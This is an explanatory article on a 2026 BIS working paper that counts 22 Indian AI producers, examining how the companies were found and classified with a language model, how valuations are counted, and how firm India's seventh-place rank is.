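# India's place in the AI industry: the BIS count of 22 AI producers and the evidence around it

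## The BIS paper and its terms

India has 22 companies that produce artificial intelligence (AI) and are worth more than $500 million each, by the count of two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. Kumar Rishabh and Vatsala Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, found 1,246 such companies in 32 economies, so India's share of the count is a little under 2 per cent. By the combined valuation of its companies the country stands higher, in seventh place, between Japan and the United Kingdom. (The ranking treats the euro area as one economy.)

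Very little of that value belongs to companies that develop AI models, the trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Business Standard's *India hosts 22 AI producers, but cloud services dominate value* (2026), the newspaper report that drew attention to the India figures, called the amount "negligible". Almost all of the value is in a category called cloud and related infrastructure, where Rishabh and Shreeti put Indian IT services companies such as Wipro. What seventh place shows about AI in India therefore depends a good deal on how the authors define an AI producer, a layer of the supply chain and valuation.

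### The authors, the bank and the dates

The BIS was founded in 1930 and has its head office in Basel, Switzerland. Sixty-three central banks own it, including the Reserve Bank of India. It provides banking services to central banks and gives them a place to confer. Its Monetary and Economic Department researches policy questions that concern central banks and produces the working papers.

A working paper is research that economists circulate for others to use and criticise, often before a journal has reviewed it. According to its imprint, this one gives the views of its authors and not necessarily those of the BIS. "The BIS ranks India seventh" is therefore shorthand for the weaker claim that India came seventh in a dataset built by two economists who work there.

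The BIS staff pages list Rishabh as a technical advisor who joined in 2025, after working as an economist at the Reserve Bank of India and then earning a doctorate at the University of Basel. Shreeti, according to the BIS, joined in September 2022 with a new doctorate from the Toulouse School of Economics. She specialises in industrial organisation, the study of how companies compete and why some markets have few sellers and others many, and focuses on digital markets in emerging economies.

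The bank released *The geography of AI firms* on 20 April 2026. Rishabh and Shreeti had dated that first version 15 April, and a later version is dated 19 May. The later version adds charts on the kinds of investment AI companies make, but India's count and rank are the same in both. Business Standard reported on the paper on 7 August, but the paper's counts and valuations describe 2025.

### Five layers, from chip to screen

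Rishabh and Shreeti divide AI production into five layers. A single chatbot request, such as someone in Pune asking ChatGPT to explain a clause in a rental contract, passes through or depends on all five.

The calculation that produces the answer runs on a chip, probably a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. A GPU can perform thousands of calculations at once, which AI requires. Nvidia designs the chip, and other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, manufacture it. Nvidia and TSMC belong to the compute layer, along with makers of circuit boards, servers and networking equipment.

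The second layer is cloud and related infrastructure. The chips that Nvidia sells sit in data centres, which are buildings full of servers with the power and cooling to keep them running. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, can rent time on these machines from Microsoft through Azure, one of the large cloud platforms.

Data tools were used before the question arrived. Developers train a model on large amounts of text and other material. People then rate its answers, and the developers adjust it towards the answers people prefer, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies such as Scale AI sell labelled data and human ratings, and others in the layer sell software for training and deploying models.

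The chip runs the model, a very large set of numbers whose values come from training. The model takes in the words of the question and computes, piece by piece, which words should come next. The AI models layer covers developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The person in Pune sees only the last layer, the application, which here is a text box and a reply. Other applications include Copilot, a coding assistant from the software company GitHub, and products for hospitals, banks, law firms, schools and self-driving cars. A company in this layer may well pay another company for the model inside its product.

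OpenAI, then, works in at least two layers. Rishabh and Shreeti assign every company a primary layer based on its core business, and a secondary layer if it is also active elsewhere. When they divide a country's valuation among the layers, they count each company's full value in its primary layer.

The scheme is about a year older than the count. Leonardo Gambacorta, who heads the BIS's Emerging Markets unit, and Shreeti set it out in March 2025 in a BIS paper on the AI supply chain. Their summary of that work, *Unpacking the AI supply chain* (2025), has the same five steps under slightly different names.

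| Layer in the 2026 count | Name in 2025 | What companies in the layer sell |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Hardware | Chips, circuit boards, servers, networking equipment |
| Cloud and related infrastructure | Cloud infrastructure | Data centre facilities and cloud services |
| Data tools | Training data | Data, labelling, human feedback, software for training and deploying models |
| AI models | Foundation models | General-purpose machine-learning models |
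| AI applications | AI applications | Products for end users with AI models built in |

The second row matters most for India. In 2025 Gambacorta and Shreeti illustrated the cloud layer with Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Those three took nearly 74 per cent of the world market for rented basic computing capacity in 2023, according to the extracts from the March 2025 paper in Conversable Economist's *The AI Market Ecosystem* (2025), a post on an economics blog. Wipro and HCL Technologies do different work, building, integrating and running software systems for clients, so saying that India's AI value lies in "cloud" may mislead readers. Rishabh and Shreeti acknowledge in a footnote that these companies' business is closer to systems integration and cloud consulting than to operating cloud platforms, and that infrastructure was the closest fit among the five layers.

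The layers also differ in how hard they are to enter, which is one reason for economists to treat them separately. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the GPU market when Gambacorta and Shreeti wrote. They attributed this to an early start and to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which comes only with its chips and which programmers are reluctant to abandon. Cloud customers face fees for moving their data out. The extracts in Conversable Economist mention more than 300 foundation models from 14 companies, but OpenAI's GPT-4 alone took 69 per cent of world revenue from generative AI in 2023. These market shares are now out of date. The high fixed costs and the expense of switching suppliers change more slowly, and they affect what a country can expect if it tries to move from one layer into another.

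A report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI as a "five-layer cake" of energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. The BIS scheme also has five parts, but the CSET report's list includes energy and has no layer for data, so shares of value under the two schemes are not comparable.

### Producing AI and using it

Rishabh and Shreeti count companies that produce AI, such as a seller of software that reads X-rays, and exclude those that only use it, such as a hospital that buys the software. They include sellers at every step of the supply chain, so a manufacturer of circuit boards for AI servers counts as an AI producer, just as OpenAI does.

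Some companies both produce and use AI. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), a study of the 20 largest AI companies, records separately whether a company sells a given product or builds it only for its own operations. Large American and Chinese companies often sell products in some layers of the supply chain and build only for themselves in the rest. Smaller companies more often do just one or the other, but even for them the difference can be slight. An insurer that writes its own claims software with AI in it is a user, but it becomes closer to a producer once it licenses that software to a competitor.

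Because of this distinction, the count of 22 doesn't measure how many Indians use chatbots or how many Indian companies use AI in their operations. It also doesn't include every Indian company that sells AI. Rishabh and Shreeti left out companies worth $500 million or less because the data on them are relatively poor, and that excludes most young start-ups. A company can count as an AI producer even if AI brings in only part of its income, as with TSMC, which also makes chips for phones.

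### Valuation, revenue and what a country gains

In the paper, a listed company's valuation is its market capitalisation, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. A private company's valuation is the latest available estimate, which is usually based on the price investors paid for a stake when the company last raised money and may be out of date.

An imaginary software company in Bengaluru has 100 million shares at $100 each, so its valuation, or market capitalisation, is $10 billion. It sold $2 billion worth of services last year, which is its revenue, and a tenth of those sales were related to AI. The full $10 billion still counts towards India's total, because market capitalisation is the price of the whole company. If the share price then falls to $50, India's total drops by $5 billion, even though the company has the same staff and clients.

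A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, while revenue is what customers have already paid, so AI companies' share of market value can differ widely from their share of revenue. Rishabh and Shreeti found that AI producers in the United States made up 40 per cent of the stock market's value in 2025 but only around 13 per cent of listed companies' revenue in 2024. In Korea, the shares were 39 and 13 per cent. In every economy they analysed, the median AI producer also had a higher price relative to its annual profit than the median company outside AI. This is consistent with investors expecting faster growth from AI companies, as Rishabh and Shreeti suggest, so a ranking by valuation would shift if those expectations changed.

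The AI companies of Chinese Taipei, the BIS's name for Taiwan, are together worth more than twice its gross domestic product (GDP). GDP is the value of what an economy produces in one year, while a valuation is a price today for profits over many years to come, so the ratio between them does not measure AI's share of the Taiwanese economy.

Neither figure measures how much a country gains from AI. A country gains through wages, taxes and profits, and through whatever its people and businesses save or improve by using the technology. The shareholders of the company in Bengaluru may live in London. A foreign company's research office in Hyderabad pays Indian salaries but adds nothing to India's total AI valuation. If a clinic in Bihar keeps better records with the help of an American chatbot, Indian patients benefit, but the valuation counts toward the American total. Rishabh and Shreeti do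 not estimate these gains. As a next step for research, they propose linking data on where companies produce AI with data on where people adopt it.

### The missing map and sovereign AI

Before this paper, economists had written about AI mostly in terms of its effects on jobs, productivity and growth where people adopt it. They had written less about the companies that supply the technology, and most of the company-level work covered listed companies in the United States. Rishabh and Shreeti saw that this work left out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and nearly all companies outside the United States. They also wanted to help officials, who need to know which AI companies their country has to judge where it has an advantage or what it might lose by regulating them. They have made their dataset public for this purpose.

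Some of the governments concerned are pursuing sovereign AI, a policy of having AI models, hardware or data under a country's own control. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American think tank Brookings, connects the idea with growing dependence on a few companies and jurisdictions. It defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that increase a country's capacity to decide for itself about critical AI infrastructure and its use, and does not require complete self-sufficiency. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more governments now pursue such strategies, while large-scale compute and advanced model development remain in a few countries.

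Frost and colleagues describe a trade-off between the resilience a country gains by building capacity at home and the waste of duplicating expensive infrastructure that already exists elsewhere. They expect few countries beyond the United States and China to produce companies that span all the layers, and suggest that smaller economies may do better by focusing on one layer, such as applications or models adapted to a specific purpose.

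India's government has chosen a broad version of sovereign AI. In August 2026 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that keeps an index of sovereign AI projects, named India among a handful of places with programmes in operation for compute, models and data. This is compatible with a "negligible" value in AI models, because CNAS tracks government programmes, while Rishabh and Shreeti add up what investors think companies are worth. A public programme can pay for chips and produce a working model years before any company in the country is valued highly for building one, and such a company may never appear.

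## How 1,246 companies were found and sorted

To add up what investors think AI companies are worth, Rishabh and Shreeti first built a list of those companies from PitchBook, a commercial database that covers listed and private companies in many countries. They narrowed its entries in three steps, dropped companies below a minimum valuation and assigned the rest to layers of the supply chain.

### Tags, screening and review

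PitchBook's research team tags companies with "verticals" based on their descriptions, products and industry. Rishabh and Shreeti used three of these tags: AI and machine learning, big data, and cloud and DevOps. (DevOps is the work of releasing software and keeping it running.) With the AI tag alone, they would have missed much of the supply chain, because PitchBook often files chip designers, cloud providers and data companies under the other two.

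The three tags also bring in companies that only use AI. In the second step, the two economists used GPT-5 Pro, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to sort the companies into AI producers, AI users and companies unrelated to AI, based on PitchBook's description of each company. They kept only the producers.

They then reviewed the results by hand, economy by economy, over several rounds. They settled cases where the model had too little context and added companies the tags had missed. Reviewers can add only companies they know of or look for, so this step probably helps well-known companies more than obscure ones.

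The last filter was the $500 million floor, which excludes companies with poorer data. That left 1,246 companies in 32 economies, or 25 if the euro area counts as one, so eight of the euro area's 21 members have at least one company on the list.

Rishabh and Shreeti do not report how many companies each step removed, but other counts give an idea of the scale. PitchBook had tracked 34,900 AI companies by 2026, according to *Bay Area Bonanza*, an article in the magazine Site Selection. The BIS list is less than 4 per cent as long. *European AI Competitiveness Beyond Frontier Models*, from the think tank interface, covers 24,468 active AI start-ups in the European Union, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. It uses another database, Dealroom, and includes only companies launched between 2012 and 2025. The BIS count for the United States, the euro area and the United Kingdom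 is about 800 companies of any age. The two sets of places differ a little, but most of the gap must come from the floor.

### The classification prompt

GPT-5 Pro sorted the companies one at a time, using PitchBook's short business description and a set of keywords for each. The prompt barred outside knowledge, so even a famous company had to be assigned to a layer based on a few lines of text. Rishabh and Shreeti set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero so that the same input would give the same answer. Because the wording of the prompt can determine where a company is placed, they print it in full in Appendix C (Appendix B in the April version).

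For each company, the model returned a primary role chosen from seven labels, a secondary role if the text clearly supported one, two yes-or-no flags about AI, and a short note if needed.

| Label in the prompt | Businesses that belong under it |
|---|---|
| Compute | Chips, chip manufacturing, packaging and testing, circuit boards, servers, networking equipment |
| Infrastructure | Cloud hosting, data centres, managed computing clusters, content delivery networks, telecoms and internet providers, managed networking |
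| Data tools | Data sets, labelling, synthetic data, databases, software for monitoring and evaluating AI systems |
| Models | Language models and other AI models, training, fine-tuning, paid access to a model |
| Applications | Software products for end users |
| Other | Businesses clearly unrelated to the supply chain, such as mattresses or food |
| Unclassified | Companies whose description gives too little information |

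No label mentions consulting, outsourcing or systems integration, the work of companies such as Wipro.

The model had to assign a role even if the description never mentioned AI, a rule that appeared at the top of the prompt and was marked as critical. The rule makes sense for the early stages of the supply chain, where a factory that packages chips may be essential to AI but describe its business only in terms of semiconductors. But it also gives a layer to businesses with only a loose connection to AI. A mobile phone operator belongs under infrastructure whether or not any AI runs on its network. With telecoms and managed networking included, the infrastructure category is much wider than "cloud infrastructure", the term Gambacorta and Shreeti used in *The AI supply chain*.

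The wording of the description determines both flags. The producer flag is 1 only if the text contains an explicit AI term, such as "machine learning" or "computer vision", and makes clear that the company sells it to customers as a capability. The user flag is 1 only if the text states that the company uses AI in its own operations or products without clearly selling it. If the description has no AI terms, both flags are 0.

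The paper does not explain how these answers were used to divide the companies into producers, users and unrelated companies. The chip-packaging factory, for example, has compute as its role and 0 for both flags. If a company needs a producer flag of 1 to stay on the list, the factory drops out, and there was little point in requiring a role for it. If a role in any of the five layers is enough, the factory stays. So does a company that sells ordinary payroll software, provided it has one of the three PitchBook tags, because the prompt puts end-user software under applications with or without AI.

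The producer screening may also have had a separate prompt. The appendix presents this one as the prompt for "supply chain classification", and in the main text Rishabh and Shreeti describe the sorting into layers as following a "similar methodology" to the earlier screening, which could mean they ran the model twice. Either way, the manual review presumably removed the payroll companies. The extent of that review is a little unclear, because the main text describes several rounds for every economy, while the appendix mentions a manual check of a random subset of classifications.

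### An invented IT services company

An imaginary company in Chennai shows how the rules apply to the kind of business that most affects India's total. Its PitchBook entry might read: "Provider of information technology services. The company integrates business software, moves clients' systems to the cloud and manages their networks." Its keywords are systems integration, cloud migration and managed services.

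Infrastructure fits the company well because its entry mentions managing clients' networks, and the prompt lists managed networking under that label. Its work on cloud systems also supports the label, although it helps clients move to a cloud that Amazon or Microsoft owns. The company makes no hardware, which rules out compute, and it doesn't sell data, models or a packaged software product. "Other" is for businesses clearly unrelated to the supply chain, and the description is too detailed for "unclassified".

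Small changes to the entry change the answer. The table gives the answers that seem to follow from the rules, though a model's answers could differ.

| Change to the entry | Primary role | Secondary role | Producer flag | User flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Infrastructure | None | 0 | 0 |
| Adds that the company uses machine learning to assign staff to projects | Infrastructure | None | 0 | 1 |
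| Adds that it sells banks its own AI software for detecting fraud | Infrastructure | Applications | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves out the cloud and network work | No clear fit | None | 0 | 0 |

The company could have the same staff, clients and income in all of the first three rows. Only the description differs, which someone at PitchBook wrote to give investors a rough idea of what the company does. If the producer flag decided who stayed on the list, adding one sentence about fraud detection to its description would be enough to include the whole company.

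No answer fits the fourth row well under the prompt, so a person would have to decide. Rishabh and Shreeti did so for Wipro and HCL Technologies, and they justify classifying both companies as infrastructure by their revenue from cloud services. Business Standard called the concentration of India's AI value in that layer largely an artefact of the classification. Rishabh and Shreeti write in their footnote only that some subjectivity is unavoidable and that "interpretation can differ".

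### How well language models sort companies

Rishabh and Shreeti report no error rate for GPT-5 Pro on their task. Other researchers have tested language models on similar work and found mixed results.

The best figures come from a task with clear categories. *Industry Classification of GitHub Repositories Using the North American Industry Classification System* (2026) used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to assign software projects to the industries they serve. The researchers checked 2,421 labels and found that 97 per cent were correct. In manufacturing and in wholesale trade the figure was only 73 per cent, because the model confused software made for those industries with general tools for operations and supply chains. The Chennai example shows a similar difficulty with companies, since a general-purpose business doesn't fit neatly into a specific category.

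*InsurTech innovation using natural language processing* (2025) is closer to the BIS task because its models had to classify businesses. The researchers asked for the three most probable codes from the same North American system and concluded that language models have difficulty classifying businesses accurately. Some answers contained codes that don't exist, and others had six digits where the researchers had asked for two. The BIS prompt avoids most of these problems because it provides only seven labels and defines each one, so the model has little to recall from memory.

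No classifier, including GPT-5 Pro, can recover facts that a short description leaves out. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) deals with coding economic activities for Spain's official statistics from descriptions that are often between one and ten words long. Many are incomplete or ambiguous, and even human experts find them hard to code. An automatic tool called CodIA was right 63 per cent of the time when it had to give a single code. GPT-5 Pro should have done much better with the BIS scheme, which has far fewer categories than Spain's classification.

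*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of annual reports, is relevant to separating AI producers from users. It used a language model to label passages about AI and compared the labels with a person's on 474 passages from 15 companies. The model found 91 per cent of the passages that mentioned an AI vendor, but a third of the passages it marked as mentioning one did not. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of labels, agreement was 0.73 for the broad type of mention but only 0.41 for the finer question of the type of AI adoption. These figures are approximate because one person wrote the reference labels and the researchers then reviewed the disagreements.

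If GPT-5 Pro also tended to include too many companies, the manual review could correct that. A reviewer could check all 22 Indian companies on the final list, so outright mistakes among them are probably rare. Companies that the model wrongly dropped as AI users are harder to notice because they are no longer on the list. A review also cannot help much where the model followed rules that fit badly, as they do for IT services.

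### What the rules do to a country's total

An imaginary country with four AI businesses illustrates the effect of the other choices. One is an IT services company worth $40 billion that earns 5 per cent of its revenue from AI. Two are young companies that develop AI models, worth $600 million and $450 million. The last is a research office where 5,000 engineers design chips for an American company.

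| Business | Value added to the country's total | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| IT services company | $40 billion | Cloud and related infrastructure |
| Larger model developer | $0.6 billion | AI models |
| Smaller model developer | 0 | None |
| American company's research office | 0 | None |

The country's total is $40.6 billion, of which cloud and related infrastructure make up 98.5 per cent and AI models 1.5 per cent. Suppose instead that someone counted only the AI part of each business, split the services company by share of revenue, and dropped the floor. The services company would then add $2 billion and the two developers $1.05 billion. The total would fall to about $3 billion, and AI models would make up just over a third of it.

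This second method is also flawed, because investors may pay more for a dollar of AI revenue than for a dollar from older services, and many companies do not publish their AI revenue separately. Whole-company valuation uses a number that exists for every listed company. But if the services company's shares rise 3 per cent because it has won a large payroll contract, that method adds $1.2 billion to the country's AI total, more than both model developers are worth together.

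If the smaller developer raises money at a $550 million valuation, above the floor, its contribution goes from zero to the full amount, though its technology may have hardly changed. Because the floor is in dollars, a listed Indian company just above it can also drop off the list when the rupee weakens.

The research office does not count because Frost and colleagues assign each company to the jurisdiction where it has its headquarters. They state this rule in the notes to their chart of the 20 largest AI companies, where they also say that valuations cover the whole company and are not divided among layers.

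Rishabh and Shreeti do not explicitly repeat either rule in the working paper. They refer to companies "based in" an economy without defining the phrase. Headquarters are still the most likely criterion, because Frost and colleagues took their 20 companies from an early draft of the same research, and Rishabh and Shreeti worked on both publications. The whole-company rule follows from the calculation, since they mention no adjustment for the share of a company's business that is AI.

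A company's headquarters are not always easy to determine. A start-up may have its founders and engineers in Bengaluru and its legal parent in Delaware or Singapore, and neither publication explains how the authors classified such companies. If they used the legal parent's location, India's count would leave out some companies that most people would call Indian.

The PitchBook list could also include both a parent company and its separately listed subsidiary, each at its full valuation, if both sell something in the supply chain. Rishabh and Shreeti keep only the ultimate parent of each group when they use financial data from S&P Global, for instance to work out AI companies' share of all listed companies' revenue. This avoids counting the same money twice, but they describe no such restriction for the PitchBook list.

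### PitchBook outside the United States

A company missing from PitchBook can enter the list only through the manual review, so PitchBook's coverage of India matters. On its help pages, PitchBook names North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, which includes India, as its priority areas for tracking investors, with recent expansions into the Middle East, North Africa and Latin America. It also warns that it does not regularly update entries outside its tracking scope, some of which it added only because clients asked for them. Such an entry could show a private company's old valuation for years.

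Independent evidence on accuracy comes mainly from Europe. *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases* checked eight databases against verified records of 339 financing rounds in 108 companies, most of them European. PitchBook, VentureSource and Crunchbase had the best coverage and accuracy. The databases were more likely to include a round, and its valuation, if the round was large.

That pattern supports the authors' reason for the floor, because companies worth more than $500 million have usually raised the kind of money that databases record. It is weaker evidence for India, where nobody seems to have made the same comparison. The gap probably has little effect on India's total, because large listed companies have a public share price, which PitchBook does not need to estimate. Missing or outdated entries would matter more for private companies, including any Indian model developer close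 to the threshold.

Other organisations that compare countries use other databases. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, bases its estimates of venture capital in AI on data from Preqin, according to its methodological note *Preqin data*. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, produced with the Georgetown centre CSET, use Crunchbase for companies and investment. Both measure money flowing into private companies, so an established, listed IT services company adds little or nothing to them. India can therefore rank quite differently in these sources than in the BIS paper without either figure being wrong.

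### What outsiders can check

The public dataset may not identify individual companies. In the summary on the BIS website, Rishabh and Shreeti promise the "country-level data set". Readers could use data at that level to confirm India's total and its division among the layers, but not to identify the companies counted. The text of the paper names only two of the 22, Wipro and HCL Technologies.

Someone with a PitchBook subscription could run the published prompt on Indian companies and compare the result with the count of 22. The two would probably differ somewhat even if the model behaved exactly as before, because PitchBook revises its descriptions and the authors do not list the companies they added or removed by hand. Without the names, an outsider who thinks an Indian company is missing cannot tell whether it lacked the right tag, failed the screening or was worth too little.

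## India's count, rank and division by layer

India has 22 AI producers, which ties it with Canada for seventh place by number. It also ranks seventh by combined valuation, behind Chinese Taipei and Korea, which have fewer producers, and ahead of Israel and the United Kingdom, which have nearly twice as many.

The table gives the counts and ranking by value that Rishabh and Shreeti report for 2025, and the layer in which they place most of each economy's value.

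| Economy | AI producers | Place by number | Place by value | Layer with most of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nearly 700 | 1 | 1 | More evenly spread than elsewhere |
| China | About 250 | 2 | 2 | Applications |
| Euro area | 59 | 3 | 3 | Applications |
| Israel | 42 | 4 | Below 10 | Applications |
| United Kingdom | 40 | 5 | 8 | Compute or applications |
| Japan | 26 | 6 | 6 | Compute |
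| India | 22 | 7 (joint) | 7 | Cloud and related infrastructure |
| Canada | 22 | 7 (joint) | 9 | Applications |
| Chinese Taipei | 20 | 9 | 4 | Compute |
| Korea | 15 | 10 | 5 | Compute |

Australia is tenth by value. The ten economies in the table together have almost 1,200 companies, which leaves about 50 for the other 15 economies in the dataset.

Even without dollar figures, the ranking allows some comparison of company sizes. India's 22 companies are worth more in total than the UK's 40, so the average British company on the list is worth at most 55 per cent as much as the average Indian one. The average Israeli company is worth at most 52 per cent as much. Korea's 15 companies are worth more in total than India's 22, so the average Korean company is worth at least 1.47 times as much as the average Indian one. India's total comes from fairly few, fairly large companies, as one would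 expect if established IT services groups make up most of it.

### How large India's total could be

The text of the BIS paper contains no dollar total for India. An appendix chart shows one bar for each economy, split between listed and private companies, on a logarithmic scale, where $100 billion is as far from $1 trillion as $1 trillion is from $10 trillion. This lets the United States and Australia fit on one chart, but economies that differ by tens of billions of dollars can look almost equal.

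What Rishabh and Shreeti write about Korea implies a rough ceiling for India. Korea's AI producers were worth about half of its GDP of around $1.9 trillion. India ranks two places lower, so its AI producers must be worth less than about $950 billion, which is under a quarter of its GDP of roughly $4 trillion. The true ratio is probably well below that. Rishabh and Shreeti name Japan, Israel and China as the next economies by this ratio, after Chinese Taipei, the United States and Korea, and do not mention India.

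The paper also compares AI producers with all listed companies in the same economy. In India, AI producers earned less than 6 per cent of listed companies' revenue in 2024, against about 13 per cent in the United States and Korea. They accounted for less than 5 per cent of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines), against 23 per cent in the United States and 26 per cent in Korea.

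China, the euro area, Japan and Israel, like India, had less than 6 per cent of revenue, and every economy except the United States and Korea had less than 5 per cent of capital expenditure. If anything, the figures overstate India's share, because they include each AI producer's whole revenue.

India's total also partly reflects how much investors will pay for a given profit. In Rishabh and Shreeti's data, the median Indian AI producer had a higher price-to-earnings ratio in 2017–24 than in 2010–16. The ratio also rose in most other large economies, though not in Korea.

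### The paper's words and the newspaper's

On the division by layer, Rishabh and Shreeti write only that cloud and infrastructure companies "contribute the most" to India's valuation, which could mean a share of 95 per cent or 45 per cent.

Business Standard goes further, using "almost all" and "negligible" and calling India's presence in compute "thin". The paper's text doesn't describe India in any of these terms. The newspaper presumably took them from a chart that shows each economy's value as a single bar divided among the five layers. A reader can tell from such a bar that a segment is very small, but not whether it is 1 per cent or 3 per cent. "Negligible" is therefore safe only as a rough description, and it doesn't establish that no Indian model developer is on the list.

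The text is not a perfect guide to the chart either, because it contradicts itself on the UK. Rishabh and Shreeti put the UK among the economies with most of their value in compute and, two sentences later, among those with most of it in applications. Exact shares have to come from the public dataset.

India's AI industry may look more varied by number of companies than by value. Rishabh and Shreeti say that Chinese Taipei, Australia, Switzerland, Hong Kong and Sweden have companies in at most two layers, while the United States, China, the euro area, Japan and the UK have companies in all five. India is in neither group, which suggests that its 22 companies cover three or four layers, although both lists give only examples. A handful of application companies worth $1 billion each would add variety but barely change a total value dominated by companies many times their size.

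Business Standard also attributed the phrase "largely an artefact" to the authors, but their footnote concerns only the layer in which Wipro and HCL Technologies belong, not whether they are AI producers. If IT services belong under applications, most of India's value moves to that layer, but its total and rank stay the same. If the companies should not count as AI producers, or should count only for their AI business, India's total falls and it may lose its place.

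### The diversification index for India

Rishabh and Shreeti summarise the spread of value across the layers with a diversification index. They square each layer's share of an economy's total, add the squares and subtract the sum from one. In symbols, with s₁ to s₅ as the five shares:

D = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

The index D can also be read as the chance that two dollars picked at random from the economy's total AI valuation come from different layers. It is 0 if one layer has all the value, 0.5 if two layers have half each, and 0.8 if all five have equal shares.

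The paper's text does not state India's score. An illustrative split that fits Business Standard's description is 95 per cent in cloud and related infrastructure, 3 per cent in applications and 2 per cent in compute. The squares of these shares are 0.9025, 0.0009 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.9038, so D is about 0.10. The small layers barely affect the result, and D would be the same if the 2 per cent were in AI models instead of compute.

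The next table applies different treatments of IT services to that split, starting from a total of 100. All the figures are illustrative.

| Treatment | Total | Cloud | Applications | Compute | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 100 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0.10 |
| Move all the cloud value to applications | 100 | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0.04 |
| Move half of it to applications | 100 | 47.5% | 50.5% | 2% | 0.52 |
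| Remove IT services companies worth 30 | 70 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 0.14 |
| Remove IT services companies worth 90 | 10 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.62 |

Reclassifying every IT services company under applications would slightly lower India's diversification index, because nearly all the value would still be in one layer. Splitting the companies between the two layers would raise the index fivefold, even though their work would not change.

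The last row has the highest index and by far the smallest total. Without IT services, India's AI industry would seem balanced, but only because so little of it would be left. A high index therefore does not mean that a country has strong companies in several layers, and it has to be read together with the total.

The classification also affects how India fits the paper's explanation of why economies specialise. After adjusting for the size of the economy, Rishabh and Shreeti found that the index was lower where manufacturing made up a larger share of GDP. They suggest that manufacturing draws an economy's AI companies towards hardware, as in Korea and Chinese Taipei. The index was higher where universities and businesses worked together more closely on research. Without such links, they argue, an economy with a strong service sector tends to specialise in applications.

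India looks like an exception to the pattern because it exports software services on a large scale but its value is in infrastructure. If its IT services companies were classified under applications, it would fit the pattern well. The correlations cover at most 25 economies, and one country's classification will not overturn them. But India should not be used as evidence for or against the explanation while its place depends on a judgement about a few companies.

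### How firm seventh place is

India ranks seventh partly because the euro area, in third place, counts as a single entry. If its members were ranked separately, India would be sixth if none of them were worth more than India, seventh if one were, eighth if two were, and so on. Eight members have at least one company on the list, so India could rank no lower than fourteenth, though it is very unlikely that all eight are ahead of it.

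The Netherlands is the country most likely to be ahead of India. It has ASML, which makes machines for chip factories and which Frost and colleagues rank among the world's 20 most valuable AI companies. That ranking does not prove that ASML is worth more than India's 22 AI producers combined. Germany could also be ahead if the list includes SAP, the business software company.

The range of India's possible rank is narrower by number of companies. The euro area's 59 companies are spread across eight members, and at most two of those members can have more than 22, since three would need at least 69 in total. India would therefore rank sixth, seventh or eighth, still level with Canada.

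Removing the IT services companies is a harder test of India's rank. Without Wipro and HCL Technologies, India would stay seventh only if the two were worth less than the gap between India's total and the UK's. If the UK's total were 80 per cent of India's, the two companies would have to make up less than a fifth of the Indian total. With a larger share removed, India would drop to eighth, and it could fall below Canada and Australia if the loss were larger still.

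Wipro and HCL are only examples in the footnote. Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, India's two largest IT services companies, do similar work, but the text does not show whether they are on the list. If they are, removing Wipro and HCL would still leave much of India's total, and a critic would have to remove all four to be consistent. If they are not, Wipro and HCL probably account for much more of the total, and India's rank depends heavily on them. The missing company names therefore matter more for India than for Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix would be near the top of any list.

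Applying a stricter rule to India alone would also be unfair. Samsung's full value counts towards Korea's total, even though it also makes televisions and washing machines. Counting only the part of each company's value that comes from AI would lower most economies' totals. India's would probably shrink by a larger fraction than those of economies whose main companies make chips for AI servers, though it is unclear how many places India would fall in the ranking.

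The $500 million floor probably lowers India's rank by number of companies. A much broader count by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese government research institute, found 37,664 AI companies worldwide as of September 2025. The United States had 13,725 of them and China had 6,003. The UK, India and Canada completed the top five (Tong, 2026, *Almost One Sixth of World's AI Firms Are Chinese, Report Says*).

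The American share was 36 per cent in the Chinese count, compared with about 56 per cent in the BIS dataset. A minimum valuation raises the American share because more companies in the United States grow large or attract high valuations. India seems to have many AI companies that are too small for the BIS list. But its place in the top five of the Chinese count is not evidence of their sales or technology, and a broad definition can include companies with little more than an AI feature in an ordinary product.

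### No Indian company in the top 20

Frost and colleagues list the world's 20 most valuable AI companies, and none is Indian. Thirteen are American, three are Chinese (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and two are Korean. The other two are TSMC in Chinese Taipei and ASML in the Netherlands. The top seven, all American and publicly traded, are together worth more than twice as much as the remaining 13 companies on the list combined.

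The five economies with a company in the top 20, counting the Netherlands as part of the euro area, are also the top five by total value. Japan, India, the UK, Canada and Australia come next, and none of them has a company in the top 20, so India ranks second among the economies without one.

India would need very valuable companies, more than a larger number of small ones, to climb the ranking. Korea is ahead with 15 companies to India's 22 because two of Korea's are so valuable. A dozen new Indian AI companies worth $1 billion each would raise India's count by more than half but add only $12 billion to their combined value, which is little compared with the value of a single company in the top 20.

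India's ranking is somewhat more reliable because its total depends on several companies rather than one giant. Chinese Taipei's total, by contrast, can drop sharply when a single share price falls. But the Indian companies that matter most are all in IT services, and bad news for that industry tends to lower their share prices together.

### Why composite rankings place India higher

India does better in several rankings that combine many kinds of evidence about AI. The best known is the Global AI Vibrancy Tool from Stanford HAI, which also publishes the AI Index. According to Business Today's *Global AI race* (2025), India came third in the latest ranking, ahead of South Korea, Japan, Singapore, the UK and Germany.

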